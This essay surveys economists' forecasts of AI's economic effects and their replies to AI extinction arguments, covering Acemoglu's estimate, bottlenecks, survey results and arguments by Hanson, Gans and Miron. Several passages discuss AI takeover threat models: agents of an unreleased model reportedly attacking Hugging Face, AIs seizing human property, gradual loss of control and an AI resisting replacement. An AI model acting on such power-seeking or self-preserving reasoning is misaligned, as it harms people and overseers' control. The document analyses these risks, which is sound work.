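This is a version of Hulten's theorem. If flour makes up 5% of a baker's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, total costs fall by 5% × 20%, or 1%. In the same way, a large improvement in a small part of the economy has a small effect on the whole.

For the first factor, Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up tasks worth about 20% of the American economy. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of those tasks within ten years. For the second factor, he averaged two experiments, one on business writing and one on customer support, and got a saving of 27% in labour costs. Because labour is only a little over half of total costs, this becomes an overall saving of about 14.4%. The sum is:

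0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6% of the economy

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years

Both experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on harder tasks, and after allowing for them he lowered the figure to about 0.53%, as Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) notes. GDP would rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. The American economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so AI would add roughly half a year of ordinary growth over ten years.

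People easily misread Acemoglu's estimate. An earlier draft put the gain at 0.71%, and the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that this meant 0.71% over a decade, or about 0.07% a year. Cowen thought a gain of 0.71 percentage points was plausible instead. If he meant every year, his estimate is ten times Acemoglu's.

Acemoglu's estimate is small because of his inputs, not the formula. If firms used AI for all of the exposed 20%, the same saving would give a TFP gain of 2.9%. If the saving also doubled, the gain would be 5.8%. The 23% figure is especially doubtful because it comes from a study of image-recognition systems, and Acemoglu applied it to every kind of AI. He also left out the possibility that AI changes science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. Anyone who expects AI to automate research will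 think he omitted the most important effect. The theorem holds only for small changes, so it could not describe an economy in which AI did most of the work.

### What Acemoglu thinks in 2026

In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over ten years and thought that firms would profitably automate about 5% of tasks, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). He calls the 5% "no more than a guesstimate" in Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*.

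Acemoglu's view of the technology has changed more. Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025) reports an interview with MIT in which he said that models learn to mimic human decision-makers and so won't get much better than them. By August 2026 he was praising AI's advances in coding and mathematical proofs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* that he also said only people with their heads in the sand could still think AI a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. According to Inc. Russia, models have improved faster than he expected, but he sees few applications that firms can easily install and that change how they produce things, so he thinks his forecast is broadly holding.

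Acemoglu's low forecast used to depend on AI models being weak as well as on firms being slow to adopt them. It now depends much more on slow adoption, and it is reasonable to keep the forecast if that reason is enough to support it. He argues that a job consists of different activities that a person coordinates easily. AI may process an X-ray technician's images, for example, but the technician also takes medical histories, organises records and talks to other staff.

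He also worries about reliability. He has dictated to speech-recognition software since 1997 because of trouble with his hands, and one recent version is advertised as 99% accurate. The remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter he dictates. A nearly perfect system can save much less work than people might expect if someone has to search for the errors.

Although he forecasts modest growth, he said in October 2026 that AI could triple unemployment within ten years if governments do nothing, according to Watson. That is hard to reconcile with his expectation that AI will take over 5% of tasks. If unemployment started at 4%, tripling it would put another 8% of the workforce out of a job. The warning makes more sense as a bad case than as his central forecast.

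### Bottlenecks

Even a very capable AI may raise output only modestly if other parts of the work stay slow. DeLong points out in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that Amazon needs a website, a warehouse and a truck to sell a product. A program that writes the website in a second doesn't speed up delivery.

Suppose that making something takes one hour of work, and that AI makes half of that work 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The job now takes 0.5/100 + 0.5 hours, or 0.505 hours, so output per hour rises by a factor of

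1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) ≈ 1.98

An infinitely fast AI would raise the factor only to 2. The half that AI didn't speed up takes 99% of the remaining time, so further improvements in AI hardly matter. The calculation also assumes that workers freed from the fast half can move to the slow half. If the number of nurses limits how many patients a hospital can treat, and its image analysts can't become nurses, the hospital treats no more patients than before.

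*From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times by the leader of an Oxford research group, applies similar reasoning to whole industries. It argues that AI could raise output in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies. Doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%, because AI will do little for care work, construction or hospitality. Even that rise would happen only if people wanted twice as many legal and banking services. If they want the same mix of goods and services as before, the formula above gives a rise of 11%.

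The usual reply is that the argument assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that AI will leave much of the work alone. If AI could do every task, there would be no slow half. The same formula shows how much depends on the last few tasks:

| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Output per hour rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

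Economists who look at today's partly automated firms see conditions near the top of this table, while people who expect AI to match humans at everything expect the economy to reach the bottom. Slow growth in the early years would not rule out the second outcome, because an economy could spend years near the top and then speed up sharply as AI learned the remaining tasks.

Acemoglu accepts the reply in principle. He told Fortune in June that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that it is near. His growth forecast assumes that AI will stay limited, so it isn't independent evidence that it will. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that some obstacles would remain however capable AI became, and they are right about many of them. Researchers running a clinical trial would still have to wait to see whether patients fall ill, and a court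 or a parliament may insist on human decisions. "Every task" also includes plumbing and mining, which need robots as well as software. Such obstacles could slow growth for a long time, though people could choose to drop the legal requirements.

### Adoption and output in 2026

By some measures AI has spread much faster than electricity did. A study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American institute, combined surveys of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Klement reports in *High hopes* that 69% of their companies used AI. That was little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, while electricity took about four decades to reach half of factories and homes. In Britain the share of companies using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% by January 2026.

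However, the use was shallow, averaging an hour and a half a week. Only 7% reported more than five hours, and three in ten companies did not use AI regularly. The bank Morgan Stanley counted far fewer regular users, about 10% of firms in late 2025, according to Faster, Please!'s *The pause before the gale*. The gap between 69% and 10% comes mostly from different definitions of use, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion. An hour and a half is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what people achieved in that time, their weekly output would rise by less than 4%.

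The executives estimated that AI had raised their own firms' productivity by only about 0.3% over the previous three years. Klement sees this as support for Acemoglu, but a low figure in early 2026 does not confirm that the gain will still be low in 2034. New technologies usually start slowly, and 0.3% is nearly half of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years, although firms' productivity is not quite the same as TFP. The same executives expected another 1.4% in the next three years, more than twice Acemoglu's figure for the decade, but companies that have just paid for AI may be too hopeful.

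Employment shows a similar delay. A Federal Reserve report of March 2026, cited by Infobae, found no general fall in job advertisements in industries that use AI heavily, though some occupations might be suffering. Young workers may be an early exception. Research from early 2026, mentioned in Bug's *Nobelovac upozorava*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell 6% over three years.

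Software and data firms' sales have held up better than their share prices. In February 2026 investors sold shares in these firms because they feared that Anthropic's new tools for legal, financial and marketing work might replace the firms' products. Faster, Please! observed that growth was slowing at many of these firms but their businesses were not collapsing, since large customers rarely abandon software overnight. Businesses that use AI have often had poor returns from it. Klement cites a widely reported 2025 MIT study in which 95% of businesses had earned nothing from AI.

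AI has spread furthest in software development, so that field best shows what happens when adoption is no longer the obstacle. A reader who replied to Klement put his software team's gain at 25 to 50%, roughly a hundred times the average in the surveys, though this is one person's guess. Bottlenecks may also help explain why Anthropic's employees felt 12 times as productive while METR found the company's models improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. Faster coding does not by itself speed up experiments, checking and decisions. Acemoglu notes that engineers spend a lot of time correcting AI-written code.

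A near doubling of the rate of progress is still far larger than any effect in Acemoglu's calculation. It suggests that parts of the economy may absorb AI at very different speeds, with the companies that build it many years ahead of the hospitals and factories that use it.

### Slow absorption and the danger from superintelligence

If most of the economy absorbs AI slowly, people will be safer in at least two ways. AI will need human help for longer if firms are slow to automate mines, power stations and chip factories, and both RAND and Richards and colleagues saw that need as an obstacle to extinction. Slow adoption also lets people find faults while the damage is small. For example, a hospital that tries a system on one ward can discover that the system invents test results before other hospitals depend on it.

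Slow diffusion protects people only from AI that they are still deciding whether to use. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, before any customer had adopted it or any firm had reorganised around it. One could answer that OpenAI deployed the model when it let thousands of agents run with a way to reach the internet. In that case, deployment can happen inside a single company within days, and the usual delays in diffusion offer no protection.

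It is hard to infer from growth forecasts whether humanity would survive advanced AI, because a laboratory that uses AI to build better AI does not have to wait for law firms to change how they charge or for builders to buy robots. It needs its own staff, enough chips and the money to pay for them. Those can run short too, but the history of electrification is little help in predicting when.

A delay may save everyone if researchers use the time to learn how to give a superintelligence safe goals, but it doesn't solve alignment by itself. Suppose that AI takes thirty years to spread through the economy and that a superintelligence then appears before researchers have learned how to do this. It will be as dangerous as one built in 2027, and it will have many more robots and automated factories to work with.

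Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this gap. They say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. The Korea Times article comes close to doing this. It calls a boom in growth an illusion, but it also lists an AI agent that escapes human control among the dangers that countries can contain only by working together.

Acemoglu doesn't find his own forecast reassuring. In a Project Syndicate article quoted by MIT News, he called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced". He worried more about AI weakening people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge than about superintelligent machines ruling over people. That weakening could happen even if AI added only 1% to GDP.

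## What economists and AI specialists forecast for the economy

Acemoglu's forecast is one economist's calculation, and other economists dispute his inputs. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They put the same questions to 52 AI specialists, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the American public. In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, Tyler Cowen expected the survey's estimates to remain the best available "for some while".

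### Who took part

The team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. Some respondents did not meet the criteria, which left the 69 economists and 52 AI specialists.

The economists came from three lists: people who study the economics of AI, people who study growth and technology, and famous economists such as Nobel prize winners. Only two of the 69 came from the famous list. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, calls them "leading economists" in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That description is generous, though 58% had at least 1,000 citations and 37% had published in one of the top five journals. The respondents were younger and more often European than the people invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups, which changed the main results little.

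Twenty-seven of the AI specialists worked at companies that build or apply the most advanced models, and 25 worked at American think tanks. Most of the accurate forecasters, known as superforecasters, had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence. The public sample came from an online panel. Karger and colleagues did not reweight these groups, and the answers of 27 volunteers can't be taken as the view of a whole industry.

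### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

People who debate AI and growth often mix up two questions: how good AI will become, and what a given level of AI would do to the economy. To separate them, the survey described three scenarios for how good AI would be in 2030. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both based on their overall beliefs and assuming a particular scenario came true.

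| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI does half of those that take a person a day | AI does almost all of those that take five days | AI outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
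| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how much firms would use it.

Economists were no more sceptical about AI's abilities than AI specialists were. They gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%, compared with 62% from the specialists, 59% from the public and 55% from the superforecasters. All four groups may have been too cautious. Christiano said in Toronto that AI completed around 40% of ten-hour freelance jobs acceptably, which is already close to the level the slow scenario expects of software four years later. His figure comes from a different test, though, and doesn't cover robots.

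### What they forecast

The economists' median forecast, based on their overall beliefs, was that American GDP would grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. That is close to the recent rate of 2.4%, but it still includes some effect from AI, since other forecasts were lower. Eight of nine official and private forecasts for the late 2020s were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two that extended to the late 2040s were lower still for that period, partly because the population is ageing. The economists also expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.5% a year around 2050, up from about 1%. If AI caused all of that rise, its effect would be more than seven times what Acemoglu estimates for the next decade.

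The table gives each group's median forecasts for the middle of the century. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | GDP growth, overall | GDP growth, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
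| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups differ most over growth in the rapid scenario. A quarter of the AI specialists gave a central forecast of 10% or more, while three quarters of the economists gave one of 4.5% or less. The specialists were also more pessimistic about how people would share the gains. Despite expecting faster growth, they put the typical household's 2050 income in this scenario at $95,000, below the economists' $100,000.

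AI accounts for only part of the fall in participation. Even in the slow scenario, economists expected participation to drop to 59.2% by 2050, mostly because of ageing. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to be 4.2 percentage points lower still, a difference of about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

The respondents were also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. For selected questions, each respondent gave an 80% credible interval, with a 10% chance that the true figure would be below it and a 10% chance that it would be above it. For the rapid scenario, the median economist's interval ran from 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. Participation near 45.5% would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

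### Where extinction appears

The survey's economic questions did not ask for the probability of human extinction, and economists raised the subject only in their written explanations of their forecasts. Some said existential risk, unrest and war could reduce GDP in the rapid scenario. A few of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts thought the United States might no longer exist.

Readers can't infer the chance of human survival from the growth forecasts. If an economist thinks the rapid scenario carries a 5% chance of extinction and otherwise expects growth of about 3.5%, her median forecast will still be close to 3.5%, because moving one outcome in twenty to the bottom of the range barely shifts the middle. If she puts the chance at 15%, her low forecast should be a total collapse, but only if she thinks the question covers extinction. A question about average growth from 2045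 to 2049 doesn't obviously cover a world with nobody left. In the same survey, economists forecast average life satisfaction in 2050 at 6.5 out of 10 in the rapid scenario, slightly below today's level, and such a figure only makes sense if people survive.

### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

Before the survey's results came out, Cunningham (2025) argued in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that people who forecast different economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite after dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts for growth around 2030, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts.

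| Source of the spread in growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from uncertainty. Of the part that comes from disagreement, views on AI's economic effects account for about fifty times as much as views on its capabilities. A blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor found this plausible, since he thought he differed from the median respondent mainly over how quickly AI would spread through the economy. He expected its effects on the whole economy to become obvious around early 2030.

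Economists still disagree about AI, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of less than about 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they think the rapid scenario would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. Two economists who differ by 13 points on its probability would therefore differ by only 0.13 of a point on growth. If both believed that the rapid scenario would bring growth of 30% a year, their growth forecasts would differ by about 3.6 points.

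Karger and colleagues show the same thing with two invented forecasters. Both expect growth of about 2% except in the rapid scenario, where one expects 6% and the other 8%. The difference between scenarios then accounts for 89% of the variance. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect enormous growth from very capable AI. The survey shows only that disagreement about capabilities matters little among people who think capabilities won't change growth much.

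The scenarios also leave some room for interpretation, so two people could imagine different machines when they read "rapid" progress. Respondents who departed from the description most often assumed better software and slower robots than it specified, which would make a low growth forecast more reasonable.

### Why 3.5% looks too low to critics

In the rapid scenario, machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. Firms would then have about two decades to put them to work before 2050, when the American economy would be worth $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion on the economists' median forecasts, a gain of 25%. The economy grew by roughly the same percentage between 2016 and 2026 without such machines.

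People who expect much faster growth argue that the supply of workers limits the economy today. If a company buys more machines but can't hire more workers, each extra machine adds less than the last. Once AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, the company can buy labour as it buys equipment, and the economy can use part of its output to build more AI and robots. If the machines also do research, productivity rises too. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Acemoglu's forecast with claims that such a process could plausibly push world growth above 30% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, while one growing at 3.5% takes about twenty.

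No group in the survey forecast growth anywhere near 30%. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose review Karger and colleagues cite, put the chance of such explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, assuming someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

In a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues also give a much higher figure, with growth rising to 15% a year in an extreme scenario where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Anthropic benefits if people believe its products will transform the economy. The 15% figure also depends on AI actually doing the work, whereas Karger's respondents could assume that AI was able to do it but that firms were slow to use it.

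Economists usually answer by pointing to bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* uses the example of a recent growth model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which is built around such "weak links". According to the essay, the model explains past automation well but is unlikely to change optimists' minds, because its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

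The economists' forecast of 3.3% growth for the late 2020s is easy to defend, because in the rapid scenario the machines may not reach their full ability until the end of that period. The forecast for the late 2040s is harder to defend. Laws, energy shortages or a preference for human services might hold growth to 3.5%, but the median economist gave growth above 7% only a 10% chance, which seems overconfident for an economy with no precedent. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical growth figures displayed prominently beside the questions.

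### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, about four and a half months after the survey closed, economists and AI researchers published a short statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (on leave at Anthropic), and Tom Cunningham of METR, who wrote the 2025 paper on forecasts. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days the total was nearing 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

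According to the four-sentence statement, AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The risks could include large-scale job losses, and the benefits much higher living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans". As The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* points out, the wording is conditional throughout, and the statement names no particular policy.

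This helps explain how it drew signatures from Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, from Cowen and Acemoglu, who disagree about AI's effect on growth, and from staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A signatory needed to believe only that a huge transformation was possible and worth preparing for, so someone could sign honestly whether they put its chance at 10% or 90%.

The statement does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Bengio signed it, although he had also signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes a separate comment in which he warned against "leaving most citizens behind" if market forces decide the outcome. His signature shows that the omission is not a denial of extinction risk,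 but the statement is not evidence that the 16 laureates support Hinton's warning.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, answered the statement on X with "You must be kidding". He accepted that AI might have big effects and carry risks, but objected to asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is partly fair, because the statement doesn't say what anyone should do. But the steam engine spread over many decades, which gave governments time to see the harm and respond. The signatories' main claim is that governments may not have that time with AI. Cochrane was also arguing about regulation for economic reasons, so his reply isn't evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

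Acemoglu signed more out of concern about the direction of AI than about its speed. He wrote that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence was in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that AI should help workers instead. Business Standard's *Economists, tech leaders urge governments to prepare for AI job disruption* reports that he also told The New York Times the damage could be severe if AI did to office work what robots did to manufacturing, only much faster. Both points are compatible with his forecast that AI will raise productivity by about half a percent in ten years.

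### How far economists still expect ordinary absorption

Brynjolfsson told the same newspaper that there had been "a notable change in the profession". He organised the statement, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, and the people who chose to sign it are not a representative sample of economists. A small Wall Street Journal survey about a month earlier suggests less of a change. Of 16 leading economists, eight expected AI to have no net effect on the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

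The typical economist's central forecast is still for growth near today's rate, and in that sense mainstream economists expect AI to be absorbed like earlier technologies. But they no longer expect AI itself to stay limited, and they don't rule out an upheaval. The economists in Karger's survey thought substantial AI progress by 2030 more likely than not, and many prominent economists have now said publicly that AI could bring a change larger than the Industrial Revolution.

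Better AI may not change economists' growth forecasts much. In February 2026, a separate panel of 54 economists, many of them professors who study AI, answered a shorter version of the questionnaire. Their median probability for the rapid scenario was 20%, twice that of the main survey, yet their median growth forecasts differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The two samples differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many economists would raise their growth forecasts substantially only after seeing AI's effects in the output figures.

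## Economists' direct replies to the extinction argument

Most economists who forecast output or jobs leave out extinction, as their forecasts allow. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, argues in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that his profession is comfortable with shocks from which an economy recovers but has largely neglected extinction, from which it could not. But a few economists have answered the extinction argument directly. Hanson and Joshua Gans doubt that AI would seize power. Tyler Cowen, Jeffrey Miron and Wim Naudé object to the evidence or the reasoning, while Acemoglu and Kaushik Basu think that another danger is nearer.

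### Gradual change under law and competition

Hanson points out that people already live among companies and governments that can do far more than any individual, and that these organisations mostly trade with people instead of robbing them. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he expects AI to arrive under "lawful capitalism", with many organisations supplying systems of similar ability. Customers would drop systems that misbehaved, courts would hold the makers liable for damage, and owners, who would bear most of the losses from a failure, would test their systems. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or managers stealing from shareholders, which usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

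This depends on innovation continuing to come in small steps, as Hanson thinks it nearly always has. The steps could still come quickly. He allows that an economy run by AI might grow so fast that people would live through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years.

Hanson also considers whether a coalition of AIs might violently seize people's property and leave most humans dead. He points out that any group with a temporary majority of force could try something similar. Working adults, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings. Economists think fear of punishment and disapproval prevents this more than kindness does, and whoever started such a seizure would have to worry about becoming the victim of the next one. An AI without human kindness would face the same deterrents.

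The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that Hanson assumes too much, because laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by pointing out that clever people could unite against everyone else but don't, because they have no common cause. AIs might be just as divided. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did work together, but nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the episode is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would unite. It does suggest that Hanson's many competing AIs could turn out to be a few very large blocs.

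The July attack also exposed a gap in incentives, since much of the damage fell on Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. Hanson would extend liability law to such cases and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. These measures should work for losses a company can pay. But a company that risks everyone's life can lose at most what it is worth, and nobody can sue after extinction. Leigh adds that developers keep the profits from more capable AI, while much of the benefit from making it safe goes to rivals and future generations, so competition may reward capability more than safety.

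Christiano has long worried about a slower loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to systems they can't check. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied this problem for decades. An employee whose boss can't see everything she does can take a little extra for herself, which economists call an agency rent. Hanson says nothing in this research suggests these rents grow as the employee becomes cleverer than her boss. But the research is about people, and a superintelligence would differ from any person in intelligence far more than people differ from each other, so the lack of such a finding isn't very reassuring.

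Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made another objection in a comment on Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He thinks Hanson sees AIs either as tools that people control or as beings with their own rights and interests. Miller worries most about systems between the two, which can act skilfully on someone's orders but may not follow them accurately. AI agents as of July 2026 fit that description fairly well.

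Hanson (2025) returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that training a mind gives you little idea of what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would require us to prevent our descendants from existing, because they will also change in ways we can't predict and be more powerful than we are.

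This is a good reply to anyone who says we can learn nothing from how AI is trained, but it is a weaker reason to expect survival. Our great-grandchildren will need air, water and farmland however strange their values are, and most of us will have died of old age before they can harm us. AI systems might need none of those things and could become powerful while we are still alive.

### What trade would protect

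Hanson's account assumes that powerful AIs would find people worth trading with. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Suppose a person can produce either 1 basket of food or 1 computer program in a day, and an AI with robots can produce either 10 baskets or 100 programs. The AI is better at both. But it gives up 10 programs for every basket it grows, while the person gives up only 1, so the AI can gain by writing programs and trading some of them for the person's food.

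In this example, a person and an AI each work for ten days. Without trade, each spends five days on food and five on programs. With trade, the person grows only food, the AI moves half a day from food to programs, and the person sells the AI 5 baskets of food for 25 programs.

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 5 baskets, 5 programs | 50 baskets, 500 programs |
| What each produces when they specialise | 10 baskets, no programs | 45 baskets, 550 programs |
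| What each has after trading | 5 baskets, 25 programs | 50 baskets, 525 programs |

Both have as much food as before and more programs. Any price between 1 and 10 programs per basket would leave both better off. An AI that is far better than people at everything can therefore still gain by buying from them.

The person's help is worth buying here because the AI has only ten days. In reality, an owner can copy software and build more robots, and will keep doing so as long as each machine earns more than it costs. Competition then pushes the price of a day's work down towards a machine's running cost. If a robot that can do a person's job costs $2 a day in electricity and parts, nobody will pay a person much more than that. Someone who needs $10 a day for food would starve, even though she still had a comparative advantage in something, because Ricardo's theory doesn't guarantee that she can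 live on what she earns. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

Hanson accepts this. He expects AI wages to stay near the cost of running an AI, because the number of AIs can grow so easily. In his analysis, wealth shifts towards the AIs and towards people who own AIs or the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need. Almost no one today owns such assets. He writes that if the change came suddenly, most humans might starve unless there was enough charity. He suggests that people buy insurance, backed by a worldwide portfolio of those assets, that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs. They would have to buy it before that happened, and somebody would have to enforce the contracts afterwards.

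The theory of comparative advantage also covers only two options, trading and not trading. An AI that could overpower the person could instead take all 10 baskets and give nothing in return. It would then have 55 baskets and 550 programs, instead of the 50 and 525 it would have after trading. Theft would still leave the AI worse off than trading if resistance from the person, police or other AIs made it lose more than it gained, but that depends on who is stronger, which Ricardo's theory does not cover.

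### An AI that fears its own successor

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017), an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from a borrowed model of a "jungle" economy in which nobody has to trade. Everyone has a strength *s*, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), and can take everything that a weaker party owns. If an AI is stronger than everybody and always wants more paper clips, it takes everything.

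A new AI starts with no strength, however, and has to spend resources to get some. Let f(s) be what the person at strength *s* owns and c(s) the cost of reaching that strength. The AI gains by becoming stronger as long as

f(s) > c′(s)

where c′(s) is the cost of the next small increase in strength. In words, the next victim must own more than it costs to become strong enough to rob them. If that is true all the way up to the strongest person, the AI ends up with everything. Up to this point, Gans agrees with Bostrom.

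Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with more specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. The paper clip AI now has the same problem that people had with it. The specialist's goal would be power, not paper clips, and it would become the stronger of the two and take all the resources for itself. The paper clip AI would then make no paper clips, so it does better to leave the specialist switched off. It would still build AIs that research better ways to make paper clips, because those pose no threat to it, but without power it would have to trade for whatever it needed. The law professor Peter Salib makes a similar case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), arguing that improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals much as they threaten people.

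Gans acknowledges that the main weakness in his argument is that an AI might be able to rewrite itself and keep its goal. It would then need no separate successor and face no risk from one. Some improvements, such as running on more chips, hardly change the system.

The result also depends on betrayal being certain. Suppose the AI expects to make a million paper clips if it stays weak, and thinks a power-seeking successor has a 99% chance of betraying it and a 1% chance of making a trillion paper clips. The gamble would yield 10 billion paper clips on average, so an AI that cares only about the total would take it.

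The AI may also have no say in whether a stronger successor is built. At present, people at AI companies make that decision, and a model's reluctance to be replaced might not stop them. The agents of July 2026 also showed little of the caution Gans expects, though none of them was building a stronger successor.

In *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans (2018) warns that the bigger risk is a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power, and adds that "We are certainly not out of the woods yet." In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) assumes that the risks of AGI are real and concludes that funders who care more about safety than profit could not contain them, because profit-seeking firms would still release unrestricted products.

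### Failed predictions, tiny probabilities and missing models

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the Harvard economist Miron recalls earlier warnings. In 1946, he notes, a committee of atomic scientists led by Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and people in the 1960s expected automation to cause mass unemployment. He concludes that such predictions overestimate harm and underestimate how well people adapt.

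But most of his other examples are of people who underestimated a new technology. Ken Olsen, the head of a computer company, saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to have a computer at home. Krugman expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer of Microsoft thought the iPhone had no chance of a large market share. All three were well informed, and Hinton thinks his critics are making the same mistake.

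Predictions of extinction will also always have failed so far, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. If the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1946, we would still have had a 45% chance of getting through all eighty years. Our survival shows that the atomic scientists were wrong to say "surely", but it doesn't show that the danger was small. Miron grants that AI could be different, and says only that he would bet against it.

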